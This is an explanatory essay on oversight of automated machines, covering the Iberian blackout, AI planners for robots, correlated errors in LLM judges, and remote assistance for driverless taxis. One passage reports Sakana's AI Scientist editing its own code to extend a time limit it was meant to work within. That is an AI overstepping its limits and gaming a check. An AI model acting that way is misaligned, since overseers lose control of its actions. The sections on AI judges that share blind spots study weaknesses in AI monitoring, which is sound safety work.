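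The table combines ENTSO-E's times with the more precise ones in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

| Time | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Cutting exports and reconnecting lines calms it but raises the voltage | Operators in Spain and France |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW over the next minute | Plant controllers |
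| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW | Overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect 727 MW | Automatic disconnection |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect a further 928 MW | Automatic disconnection |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and customers start to lose power | Automatic load shedding |
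| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects | Low-frequency protection |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Loss-of-synchronism protection |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the system collapses | Automatic disconnection |

Overvoltage protection disconnects a plant to keep its equipment from burning out. But many of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants and caused more of them to disconnect.

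Load shedding, the last defence, worked as designed. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which normally means that generation has dropped below demand. Here the frequency fell because high voltage was driving generators off the grid. Disconnecting customers did not lower the voltage and may have raised it, because the lines were then more lightly loaded.

Not every device did its job. Power Magazine reports that some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the required limits, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The Granada transformer disconnected when the 400 kV grid next to it was at only 417.9 kV, according to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. Its protection was responding to the voltage on the transformer's other side. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) notes that the panel could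 not establish why most of the plants disconnected. Nobody therefore knows how much of the cascade correct settings would have prevented.

People had almost no part in the last half-minute. Spain's operators could lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest earlier, when the voltage dipped during the power swings. The operators had 19 seconds between the Granada and Badajoz disconnections, and three more before the peninsula fell out of step with Europe. ENTSO-E concluded that there was not enough time to connect the remaining reactors.

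Human decisions mattered more before and after the collapse. The previous evening, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it overnight but decided on the morning of the 28th that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. After the blackout, people restored the grid region by region, and some of their attempts to restart local power stations failed.

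The companies involved still disagree about the main cause. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that the events far exceeded the *N−1 criterion*, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one component. That rule offers little protection when one cause disconnects dozens of plants. The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The panel's simulations support part of each account. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but more heavy spinning mass from conventional power stations would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with Europe's.

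### Diversity, circuit breakers and an overseer

Diversity reduces common causes of failure if designers plan it. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for these causes and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make two designs fail differently. A car might combine a camera with radar, because low sun can blind the camera but not the radar. Wind and solar plants might wait for slightly different lengths of time before disconnecting, so that a brief spike takes a few of them offline instead of hundreds.

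Comparing the outputs of two different programs can also reveal an error, even when it can't show which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. The Airbus A310 disconnected the computers that moved its flaps if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on, and neither detects an error when the two programs make the same mistake.

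A circuit breaker stops a failure from spreading by separating the damaged part from the rest. When Spain's grid fell out of step during the blackout, automatic protection cut its lines to France, and the rest of Europe was almost undisturbed. France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant. Limits on other machines can serve the same purpose, such as the rule that the redesigned MCAS acts only once.

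The plants that disconnected themselves were also operating circuit breakers, but their disconnections spread the failure. The outcomes differed because France was still part of a large, stable grid after it lost Spain, whereas Spain had too much reactive power and lost the plants that had been absorbing it. Before installing an automatic cut-off, designers therefore need to work out what happens on both sides of it, and what happens if every similar device operates at once. The same applies to a fleet of driverless taxis that all respond to a hazard by stopping, as many did when San Francisco lost power in December 2025.

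An overseer of the whole system monitors quantities that no local device measures. In Spain, it might have tracked how much reactive power the grid could still absorb, and how much of that capacity depended on plants that were about to disconnect. The panel recommends automatic control of shunt reactors and real-time displays of the remaining margin, and suggests that operators explore voltage control for whole zones. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) shows why such an overseer needs to consider several dangers together. The steps that damped the power swings were correct for that problem but used up some of the margin against high voltage.

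The overseer would also need alarms suited to fast events. Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts a violation only after 30 seconds. That system is not meant to trigger an emergency response, but an overseer that used the same threshold would not have raised an alarm during those 16 seconds. gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) reproduces the relevant section of the final report.

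An added overseer also needs overseeing, which brings back the regress. If local devices depend on it, one faulty instruction can affect all of them, so it becomes a new common cause of failure. Designers can limit the damage by restricting it to switching reactors and adjusting settings within a fixed range, while each plant keeps its own protection and falls back on safe settings if the link fails. Spain had still not finished some of the work by September 2026. Diario de Mallorca's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) lists synchronous compensators, which help to steady the grid, and new procedures for voltage fluctuations among the unfinished tasks.

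### Earning trust

A supervising machine should be trusted for a particular task in particular conditions, and its operator should be able to produce evidence that covers that task and those conditions. The evidence has to address the supervising machine's errors, its effects on other machines, and the controller it supervises.

| Condition | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Its limits match the harm it should prevent | A review, by people who did not write the specification, of accidents that could happen while every limit holds |
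| Its own faults do little damage | Tests with false, frozen and missing sensor readings, including their effect on a person who is trying to override it |
| It shares few causes of failure with the main controller | A list of the sensors, power supplies, software, suppliers and maintenance staff that both depend on |
| It recognises when it can't do its job | Measured rates of missed cases and false alarms, using conditions that its developers did not choose |
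| It works alongside other safeguards | Simulations and drills in which many of them act at once |
| Its settings remain correct | Regular inspections, and an investigation of every unexplained intervention |

Tests of the whole system are the easiest for operators to neglect, because nobody owns all of it. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the process of restoring the grid. The expert panel wants realistic restart tests at least every three years and joint training for grid operators and power companies.

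People can end the regress here in a way another machine cannot. An inspector who compares a plant's protection settings with the rules has weeks to do it, so slow reactions don't matter. She can also ask whether the rules still make sense. She needs accurate records and the authority to have the settings changed. Spain's rules already required conventional generators to help control voltage, but several large generators fell short, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for doing so.

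## What changes when the managing machine is a general-purpose AI model?

A general-purpose AI model can take in a plant's protection rules, its maintenance log and an operator's complaint, and assess in plain English whether the rules still make sense, as an inspector would. A voltage relay cannot do this, because it only compares one number with another. The most familiar general-purpose models are large language models (LLMs), which engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Vision-language models also accept images. Developers have begun to put such models in charge of physical machines. The model interprets a goal such as "tidy this kitchen", breaks it into steps, assigns them to robots and judges from a camera image whether the robots have finished.

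### From fixed limits to written goals

The main attraction of a general-purpose AI model is that it could handle many situations without a specific rule for each. Suppose a warehouse worker kneels behind a pallet to tie a shoelace, with one foot in the aisle. A simple runtime monitor would brake a robot that came too close to the foot. An AI model given a camera image and the instruction "keep the aisle safe" might infer that the worker is about to stand up, and send the robot down another aisle.

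| | Distance monitor | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Speed and distance | Images, text, logs, spoken instructions |
| Standard it applies | A formula | Written rules, and patterns from its training |
| Unforeseen situations | Responds only if speed or distance changes | May respond sensibly, or may not |
| Same input twice | Same output | Often a different output |
| Response time | Short and fixed | Varies, and can run to many seconds |
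| Evidence that it works | Proof, plus tests across the whole range | Tests on a sample of cases |

Nobody can define "keep the aisle safe" precisely enough to prove that the model will do it. Engineers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. A model may therefore pass a test and later fail the same one.

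Testing can still provide evidence, but it takes a lot of testing. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 100, the minimum for a second-level safety system in a chemical plant, would take 300 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the situations the model meets in service. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including a software architect for driver-assistance systems who aims for one failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, and the count would restart with each new version of the model.

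Variable response times keep large models out of the fastest control loops. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 6 metres while it waits 3 seconds for an answer. That delay is usually acceptable for dispatch and route choice, but not for braking.

One response is containment, which Bosch and colleagues list among four ways that companies establish trust in AI. As in runtime assurance, engineers restrict what the model can affect instead of trying to prove what it will do. A verified monitor can stop a robot from hitting a shelf, but it can't detect that the model has sent the robot to the wrong shelf or commanded it to put a solvent next to a heater, unless someone has written a limit covering that error.

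### AutoRT's written rules

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe an early trial at Google DeepMind. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, with more than 20 robots working at once at the busiest times. The aim was to collect varied data for training robots, not to get useful work done. Each mobile robot repeated the same cycle:

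1. The robot drives to a spot near some objects.
2. A vision-language model describes the scene in text and names five objects.
3. A language model proposes tasks, following a set of written rules.
4. A second request to a language model checks each task against the rules, and either rejects it or assigns it to one of three control methods.
5. The robot attempts one of the accepted tasks, which the software picks at random.
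6. Software scores how much the attempt differs from earlier ones.

Ahn and colleagues called the rules a "robot constitution". Some adapted the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Others required the model to avoid people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, or stated that the robot had only one arm.

Planning was easier than carrying out the plans. A fixed picking program made 73,293 of the attempts and succeeded in 21% of them. RT-2, a learned controller, succeeded in 4.7% of 936 attempts, while people driving the robots remotely succeeded in 82% of 3,060. One person supervised three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones. The researchers matched the work to the available staff, so with three robots per person, for example, fewer than a third of the attempts used remote driving.

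The researchers also checked the screening step by labelling 259 proposed tasks themselves. They judged 31 unsuitable, of which the model had rejected 17 and passed 14, so the safeguard failed in nearly half of the cases where it was needed. The model had also rejected 28 of the 228 tasks they considered acceptable.

Human operators refused the other 14 tasks, all of which were meant for remote driving. The researchers had pushed the model to propose unusual tasks for remote driving, where a person had to consider each task before the robot moved. If the model had given the same 14 tasks to the picking program, somebody watching five robots would have had to notice the problem in time.

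A harder test included people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules or the screening, only 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe. With the rules in both steps, 30 tasks passed screening, but five of them were still unsafe. Current models would probably do better than those of 2024. But Ahn and colleagues noted that telling a model to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it will, and concluded that the system needed some human supervision.

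The screening step also wasn't independent of the planner. Both relied on the same text description of the scene, so if the vision-language model left a knife out of that description, neither could take it into account.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, released in September 2025, combines more of the manager's work in one model. According to the company, the model plans multi-step jobs, passes instructions to a second model that moves the robot, and estimates whether each step has succeeded.

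### Warehouses, factories and power plants

Amazon's DeepFleet is a large AI model too, but it doesn't work with language. Amazon trained it on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots to forecast where robots will go next and where they will delay each other. A central coordinator gives the robots their tasks. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, compares four model designs by having each forecast 60 seconds of movement on seven warehouse floors that were not in the training data.

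| Design | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | Average error in a robot's path | Error in share of time lost to congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot and its neighbours | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| The floor as a network of points | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Each robot, plus the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| The whole floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

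The two largest models had the largest path errors. The researchers concluded that giving every robot a view of the whole floor wastes parameters, because congestion spreads through local interactions. But the designs also differed in their training data, so they are hard to compare directly. A path forecast that is off by nearly 9 metres would be useless for avoiding a collision, but a congestion forecast that is off by 3% could help a dispatcher reroute robots.

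When Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, it also said DeepFleet would cut its robots' travel time by 10%. Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, described the 10% as an estimate. The paper doesn't test the company's claim, because the researchers compared forecasts with recorded movements and did not compare travel times with and without the model. They hope the models will support uses such as routing and rescheduling.

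In factories and power plants, language models usually run further from the machinery. The guidance from CISA and its partners divides a plant's systems into levels, from sensors and motors at the bottom to business networks at the top. Smaller predictive models typically run at the lower levels, where they might detect a failing pump or predict when maintenance will be needed. Language models typically run at the top, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Some equipment makers now build AI into their devices, including models that predict how a power grid's frequency will change.

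More ambitious plans are harder to test. A consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry told Bosch and colleagues about a customer who wanted autonomous operation at the press of one button. The consultant thought the project had to be broken into 250 parts that engineers could test. Most of Bosch and colleagues' other interviews concern companies that use AI to write software, which makes them better evidence of how engineers think about trust than of how well AI manages machinery.

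### Models that mark each other's work

A company that lets an AI model plan its robots' work may want a second model to check the results. This helps only if the second model catches the first one's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models fail on the same questions.

Accurate models often agree by chance, so the measure has to allow for that. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If they actually match on 94%, their excess agreement is

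(0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.67

A score of zero would mean that the models' errors are independent, and a score of one would mean that they fail on exactly the same questions. At 0.67, both models are wrong on 7% of questions, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues refined this existing measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option.

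They then had nine models judge written answers from other models, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a bigger Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Choosing a judge from another developer isn't a complete solution, because the bias extended to any model that made similar mistakes.

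Across 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern on other data. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If this trend continues, a better planner and a better judge would each make fewer errors, but the judge would miss a larger share of the planner's errors because of these common-cause failures.

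Both sets of results come from software tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, with no physical machines and with models older than those in use today. Goel and colleagues found correlations but did not establish what causes the similarity. Physical work may be easier to judge in one respect, because it leaves evidence that no language model produced. For example, a scale can confirm that a box contains six bottles, or a switch that a door is shut. A judge that relies on such readings is more independent of the planner than one that looks at the same camera image as the planner.

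### What the security agencies advise

CISA and its partners are firmest about safety, by which they mean protecting people and property from physical harm. They write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. They doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself, and warn that it can produce plausible but false information that misleads operators.

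This is strong advice about safety decisions, but it doesn't forbid AI in control systems. The agencies separately advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays. They also list small predictive models that run inside local controllers, where they may balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. Helping to keep equipment in a safe state is close to a safety decision, although engineers can test a small, fixed model more thoroughly than an LLM. All of the guidance is voluntary.

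In its cautious worked example, an AI system at a fictional plant predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and recommends maintenance. If it is wrong, the company may replace a part too early. For AI that does influence control, the agencies want a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest letting a person step in at points set by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. They would rather plants send data out to an AI system than give it permanent access to the control network.

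The agencies acknowledge two weaknesses in relying on people. When AI directly influences control, problems with it can escalate before operators notice them, and operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and what they can see and hear themselves. This addresses the loss of skills, but doesn't give operators more time to notice a problem before it escalates.

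### Can only AI keep up with AI?

In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that AI must do the overseeing because human review cannot keep pace with systems that make millions of decisions. A fraud-detection model may assess millions of transactions an hour. If each review took a person ten seconds, every million transactions an hour would require about 2,800 reviewers on duty. Kazim proposes that a separate AI system monitor the first and refer serious problems to people, who would set the rules and be accountable for the results. His company, Holistic AI, sells AI governance software, and he gives no figures for how many errors an AI overseer catches.

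His argument about speed is sound, and the Iberian blackout illustrates it for physical systems. But the argument supports automatic supervision of any kind, and the fastest supervisors of physical machines are simple devices such as relays and distance monitors. A language model would often be too slow to replace them. It is better suited to reading a month of maintenance logs or comparing reports from hundreds of robots, where a delay matters little and a person can check what it finds.

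To address the worry that AI would be policing itself, Kazim requires the overseer to be independent. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that another company's product may not be independent enough. Kazim also requires actions to be reversible, which rules out much of what physical machines do.

### People with a nominal role

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way AI agents are now built damages the oversight they depend on. Agents are programs, typically built around a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They produce plans and records faster than anyone can read them, and ask the user to approve one action after another. Users stop looking closely at what they approve, and gradually lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. Bainbridge described much of this in 1983.

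Mitchell and colleagues describe another risk. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI models. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes later mistakes harder to notice. Older automation did not have this risk because a system such as a 1980s autopilot did not change in response to an inattentive captain.

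They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan already under way. Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiments. Much of the evidence they cite comes from writing, programming and other desk work, and some of it is preliminary.

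Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They observe that users hand over discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to reach the goal. A pause button then provides only nominal oversight unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. They set four conditions for effective oversight:

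- Users know what the system can do and how it fails.
- They can see enough of what it is doing.
- They have real control over its behaviour.
- They can intervene in time.

Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist in 2024 to automate research. When the program's experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A planner with access to its robots' speed settings could do something similar, so engineers should keep such limits in a controller that the planner cannot change.

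These findings concern software agents, and only some of them probably apply to physical machines. Research on drivers and plant operators showed that supervisors of physical machines also lose attention and skill. However, a supervisor can see a robot drop a box more easily than a programmer can spot one wrong line of code among thousands, but may have no time to consider whether to approve an action and no way to reverse a mistake.

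People managed by software often have even less influence than those who supervise it. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) review research on factories in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* and find that workers almost never take part in the automatic adjustments that affect their tasks. Most of that research concerns conventional scheduling and monitoring, so general-purpose AI did not create the problem.

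Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers write down their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, take regular breaks, and practise the underlying task without AI. They also suggest that "guardian agents" could watch for signs that a person's oversight is weakening, so they too would give AI a part in supervision. Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and give overseers who miss them a break or more training, but Bainbridge had warned that artificial failures make operators distrust the system. A warehouse could reduce that risk by planting the errors in recorded video during training, but it would learn less about how closely supervisors watch during a normal shift.

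## How can a few people oversee a large fleet?

People's attention drifts when they watch reliable machines, so several driverless taxi companies don't assign staff to watch particular cars. Each car drives itself and requests help from a control centre when its software is uncertain what to do. One person can then serve dozens of cars, if few need help at once.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches roadworks and cannot tell which lane the cones are meant to close. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the company's cars get help:

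1. The car sends a question, such as which lane is closed.
2. A remote worker, called an agent, looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.
3. The agent answers by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposing a path.
4. The car compares the answer with what its sensors show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

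The car goes on making decisions while it waits, and Waymo says it usually solves the problem before the answer arrives.

In remote assistance, human agents see the video as well as the car's interpretation of it, so they can notice something the software missed. They don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but, like a plant operator called by an alarm, they come to each scene unprepared.

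In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo replied that its agents work as a pool. Software assigns each request to a free agent with the right certificate, who answers in "a matter of seconds" on average and then waits for a request from any other car.

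### Who can move the car?

A half-second delay hardly matters to a car waiting beside some cones, but it matters much more in remote driving, where a distant person directly steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its overseas centres, which are in the Philippines. A remote driver would face the delay twice, once while the picture travels to the screen and again while the command travels back. At 50 km/h, a car would cover about 7 metres during the half-second round trip to the Philippines, and more while the driver reacted.

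The table below shows what each company lets its remote staff do. The permissions come from the companies' letters, and most of the delays come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office published on 31 March 2026.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise the car. One team may also prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
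| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path, nudge it and, as a last resort, drive it | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
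| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that described remote driving as part of its service. Tesla wrote in its letter that staff may take direct control as a last resort, once the car has stopped or nearly stopped, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At Waymo, only the US-based Event Response Team can do anything similar. It can prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used this tool outside training.

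Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. Waymo replies that the car makes every driving decision. Both descriptions are partly true. An agent who proposes a path doesn't control the brakes, but if the car is waiting for that proposal, the agent decides whether and where it goes next.

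A company that rules out remote driving needs another way to move a stuck car. When a stuck Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### Cars per person

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although some of those cars would have been parked or charging. The 70 also include the people who deal with collisions.

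Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish trade paper, repeats figures that a newsletter took from companies' calls with investors. WeRide, a Chinese firm, reported 40 cars per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, but only three in Saudi Arabia. Its competitor Pony AI reported 20. The companies drive in different cities and may not count operators in the same way, so the figures don't show whose technology is better. WeRide's lower figure in Saudi Arabia is more informative, because it suggests a new location can need many more people per car.

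A ratio also doesn't show how busy the people are. Forty cars that each ask a question once a day need very little attention, while 40 that ask every ten minutes would overwhelm one person. Markey asked all seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven withheld the figure, several calling it confidential. Waymo added that the raw number would reveal little about its cars, since they resolve most requests before anyone answers. This is a fair objection to counting every request, but Waymo could publish how often a car had to wait for an answer or changed its plan because of one.

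Motional reported that about 90% of its cars' requests for help in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6% did by 2026. The share fell because the cars had become better at changing lanes and going around things. The remaining requests are presumably harder on average, so cars that need help less often may need more skilled help when they do. Motional gave only percentages, so the number of requests is unknown.

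The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and announced that the senator was working on legislation covering delays, qualifications and the location of staff. Its report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Even with no delay, a remote assistant could not read a car's question and answer it within 300 milliseconds to prevent a crash.

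The ratio will matter more as fleets grow. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives a target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At one agent for every 43 cars, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty. To manage with 70, it would have to cut the work each car creates by about 85%. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, but it has not published the rate.

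### Fan-out

Researchers who study robot teams call the number of machines one person can operate the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction with a person takes. In the usual form of the equation, N is the neglect time, for which a person can leave the machine alone, and I is the interaction time:

fan-out = N/I + 1

If a warehouse robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can oversee 9/1 + 1 = 10 such robots, a number called the fan-out. While the person helps one robot, the other nine are working. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes neglect tolerance, or how long a robot can work alone, as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the design of its interface. A company can therefore raise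 fan-out with a clearer screen as well as with better robots. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise the fan-out in this example to 19.

Measured neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. A nervous operator may check on a robot after five minutes when it could have worked for nine, while a busy operator may leave it idle after it has stopped. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) argues that older models confuse the robot's capability with the operator's behaviour, which makes their predictions too optimistic. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a revised model and report that it is more accurate.

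*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulation, and finds that the largest team one person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. It also finds that choosing which robot to help first can get much more work done than serving them in order of arrival. These conclusions may be more hopeful partly because simulated operators don't get tired or forget which robot they were helping.

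### When too many cars ask at once

A simple example shows how a fleet with enough agents can become overloaded. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. I invented the request rate and answering time because the companies keep theirs secret. Each car then runs alone for 59 minutes out of 60, which gives a fan-out of 60 cars per agent, so 50 agents are busy on average. With 70 on duty, an average of 20 are free.

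Pooling makes this work well on an ordinary day. If requests arrive at random and independently of each other, a standard queueing formula predicts that fewer than one in 200 will wait. If each agent instead looked after a fixed group of 43 cars, about seven requests in ten would wait, for around three minutes on average, even though other agents were free.

The 70 agents can answer 4,200 requests an hour. The table shows what happens if the cars send requests more often and every car waits for its answer.

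| Requests per car per hour | Total per hour | Agents needed | Unanswered after an hour | Wait for a car that asks then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 50 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1.5 | 4,500 | 75 | 300 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 6,000 | 100 | 1,800 | 26 minutes |
| 3 | 9,000 | 150 | 4,800 | 69 minutes |

When requests double, the backlog grows by 1,800 requests an hour. If the rate returns to normal after an hour, the agents can clear only 1,200 old requests an hour while also answering new ones, so the backlog takes another hour and a half to clear.

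In practice, some cars would solve their own problems and leave the queue. Others would get stuck behind the waiting cars and might then ask for help.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, creating a backlog that delayed answers and added to congestion.

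The cars had few difficulties at first. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city's supervisors at a hearing that the trouble grew as the outage lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The cars kept reaching dark junctions, and more and more of them sent requests for help.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) combines the city's records with the few figures Waymo released. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually continued by itself. In up to 64, someone had to retrieve it. The figure given at a later hearing was 63 or more.

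The table covers three of the emergencies, with one entry from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the burning substation. A Waymo is blocking traffic, and they have to move it to let other crews in |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for a call near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo blocks its way |
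| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first ring Waymo's emergency hotline about that car |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire. The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue near the fire |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold |
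| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service. City staff ring again to ask when a crew will reach the ambulance |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city also counted seven times that Waymos blocked its buses or other transit vehicles.

The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline staff and retrieval crews, who, like the agents, were shared among all the cars. Suspending the service did not end the problem immediately because cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

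SFMTA warns that its records understate the effect of the stalled cars, because staff were too busy to document every case. It also warns that this effect is hard to separate from that of the blackout. Most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to Waymo. But the hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

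Koopman told Fortune that the blackout revealed an "operational management failure" more than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, and pointed out that an earthquake could leave thousands of them blocking roads. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when they have more than they can answer. He noticed Waymos blocking other Waymos, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first, and software that treats each car separately would not identify which ones.

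Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice qualifies as level 4, which requires it to reach safety without help. He argues that level 3 may be the better description if the car stops where a human driver would not.

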